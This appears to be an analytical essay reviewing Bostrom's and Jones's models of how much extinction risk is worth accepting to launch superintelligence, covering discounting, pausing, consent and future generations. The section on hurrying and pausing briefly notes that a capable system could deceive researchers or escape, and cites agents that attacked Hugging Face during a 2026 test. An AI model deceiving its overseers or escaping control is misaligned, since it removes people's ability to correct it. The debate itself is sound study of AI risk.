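| What the model includes | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% discount on each later year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life being twice as good afterwards | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
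| Plus diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life count as 33, and 40 years count as 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%. If life after launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%.

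In the last row, another decade matters more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

These choices matter most when safety research is slow. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately under the simplest version, but to wait 29 years under the version with discounting.

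All the versions in the table probably overstate how much people lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model. His constant death rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but puts too many of the deaths in the near future, because most people alive now are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

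Whether to wait another year depends on how many people would die in that year. In the simplest version, a death rate of 0.75% lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, it lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because people's risk of dying rises as they age, but the correction is still larger than most of the differences in the table.

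### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom also doubts that safety research would progress steadily. Once a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the system takes five years to arrive, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows again. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. At both levels of risk, it would be better still to skip the first five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

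Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the advice follows largely from the rates he chose. A system powerful enough to teach researchers a great deal might also be powerful enough to deceive them or escape, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test. The advice also depends on the pause actually happening. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause has the leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months. Hurrying could also leave every developer too afraid of its rivals to stop.

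He lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or exempt the armed forces and push research into secret military projects. It could also quietly become permanent.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones considers higher incomes as well as longer lives. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. The best policy is to keep using it until:

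value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

The left-hand side is the value people place on a year of life divided by their annual consumption. In the United States today, these are about $250,000 and about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. The right-hand side is 10. As people get richer they have more to lose, so the ratio eventually exceeds 10 and they stop.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. And if the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use the AI at all. Jones admits he made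 up both risk figures.

His second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different benefits:

| γ | Income grows 10% a year | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much money can improve a life, so even infinite income isn't worth much risk. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and makes a far larger risk acceptable. Longer life accounts for most of the 29%, since the break-even rule gives 25% for longer life alone at the 1% discount rate Jones uses.

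Jones and Bostrom agree that better medicine could justify taking much more risk than greater wealth could, at least for people who already live comfortably. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk for money, because each extra dollar matters more to them.

Jones leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pausing. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

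### Future generations

Life expectancy doesn't account for the future generations that extinction would prevent, and Jones and Bostrom both acknowledge that their calculations omit them. In 2003 Bostrom argued that very long delays that made extinction less likely could be worthwhile for the sake of future people.

One critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. The critic also argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

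Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it should be part of one. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in distant millennia. Another participant cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest terms.

The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. This seems right, and it weakens Bostrom's argument even on its own terms. Many existing people want humanity to continue, so extinction would defeat that wish as well as shorten their lives.

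Jones does include people not yet born. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for infinite income falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, but if AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30% to 91%. At the rates he chose, a constant level of well-being is worth about 2,000 years of that well-being in the world with AI and about 180 years in the world without it. The break-even rule then gives 1 − 180/2,000, or 91%.

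This argument only weakly supports a faster transition because it assumes that without AI, people would keep dying at today's rate forever, but slower medical research might eventually produce the same treatments.

Other estimates are lower. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk. Binder concluded that safety research might not always reduce the danger, because it could encourage such people to launch AGI sooner.

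### Consent to the gamble

A heart patient can refuse surgery, and a failed operation doesn't kill anyone else, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that killed everyone. Another LessWrong critic objected that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate. People may want their children to grow up, or to live in a world they understand, and a count of healthy years doesn't include those wishes.

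Bostrom answered that a calculation, like a doctor's advice, can inform whoever makes the decision. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate. His answer is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not entitle any company to act on the result.

People's interests also conflict. Suppose the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year. The formula for p* implies that an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying in the next year would live longer on average if superintelligence were launched once the risk fell below about 36%. A healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying this year is already as low as it would be with superintelligence, so launching this year rather than next would not lengthen her life. If everyone faces the same launch, timing it to suit the 80-year-old exposes the 20-year-old to a risk she has no reason to take yet.

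Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from a faster transition, so he thinks giving extra weight to people who are worse off strengthens the case for speed. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that many very old people value their remaining time, but it also suggests they might be reluctant to risk it.

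Older people may also disagree with the model's conclusion about what is good for them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, for example, is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In *full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration that he finds in recent papers by Bostrom and Amodei "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Amodei has since called for a slower pace.

Bostrom stresses that his results don't support any particular policy by themselves. His LessWrong critic expected people to cite them as an argument for acceleration anyway, which Bostrom called plausible. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he mentioned that a pause near the end might make sense.

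### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's models include death and a long, good life, but no lives worse than death. One LessWrong commenter thinks such lives could easily follow if powerful people made AI obey only them and used it to dominate everyone else forever. Someone replied that rulers whose machines did everything better than people would have no economic reason to keep servants. The first commenter answered that some people enjoy dominating others whether or not it is profitable. Another participant pointed to how people treat animals, which have no power to resist.

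A longer life would also prolong the suffering. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a further chance, w, that people live 1,400 years in terrible conditions. If they count each of those years as ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, the gamble is worth taking only when:

(0.9 − w) × 1,400 − w × 14,000 > 40

That requires w to be below about 8%. A 10% risk of death, though far below the 97% limit, could then be part of a very bad bet. Nobody has a reliable estimate of w, and the factor of ten is only an example.

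### Saving people without superintelligence

The argument for speed is strongest if only superintelligence can save people now alive. One of Bostrom's readers suggested freezing people when they die so that future medicine might revive them, since this would put nobody else at risk. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles to wider use.

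It would be easier to persuade people to take drugs that slowed ageing, and more limited AI might help to develop them. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, fewer would die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than during a ten-year wait at current death rates. He thinks a much slower and more cautious pace would be in people's own interests if they were also safe from other disasters, such as nuclear war.
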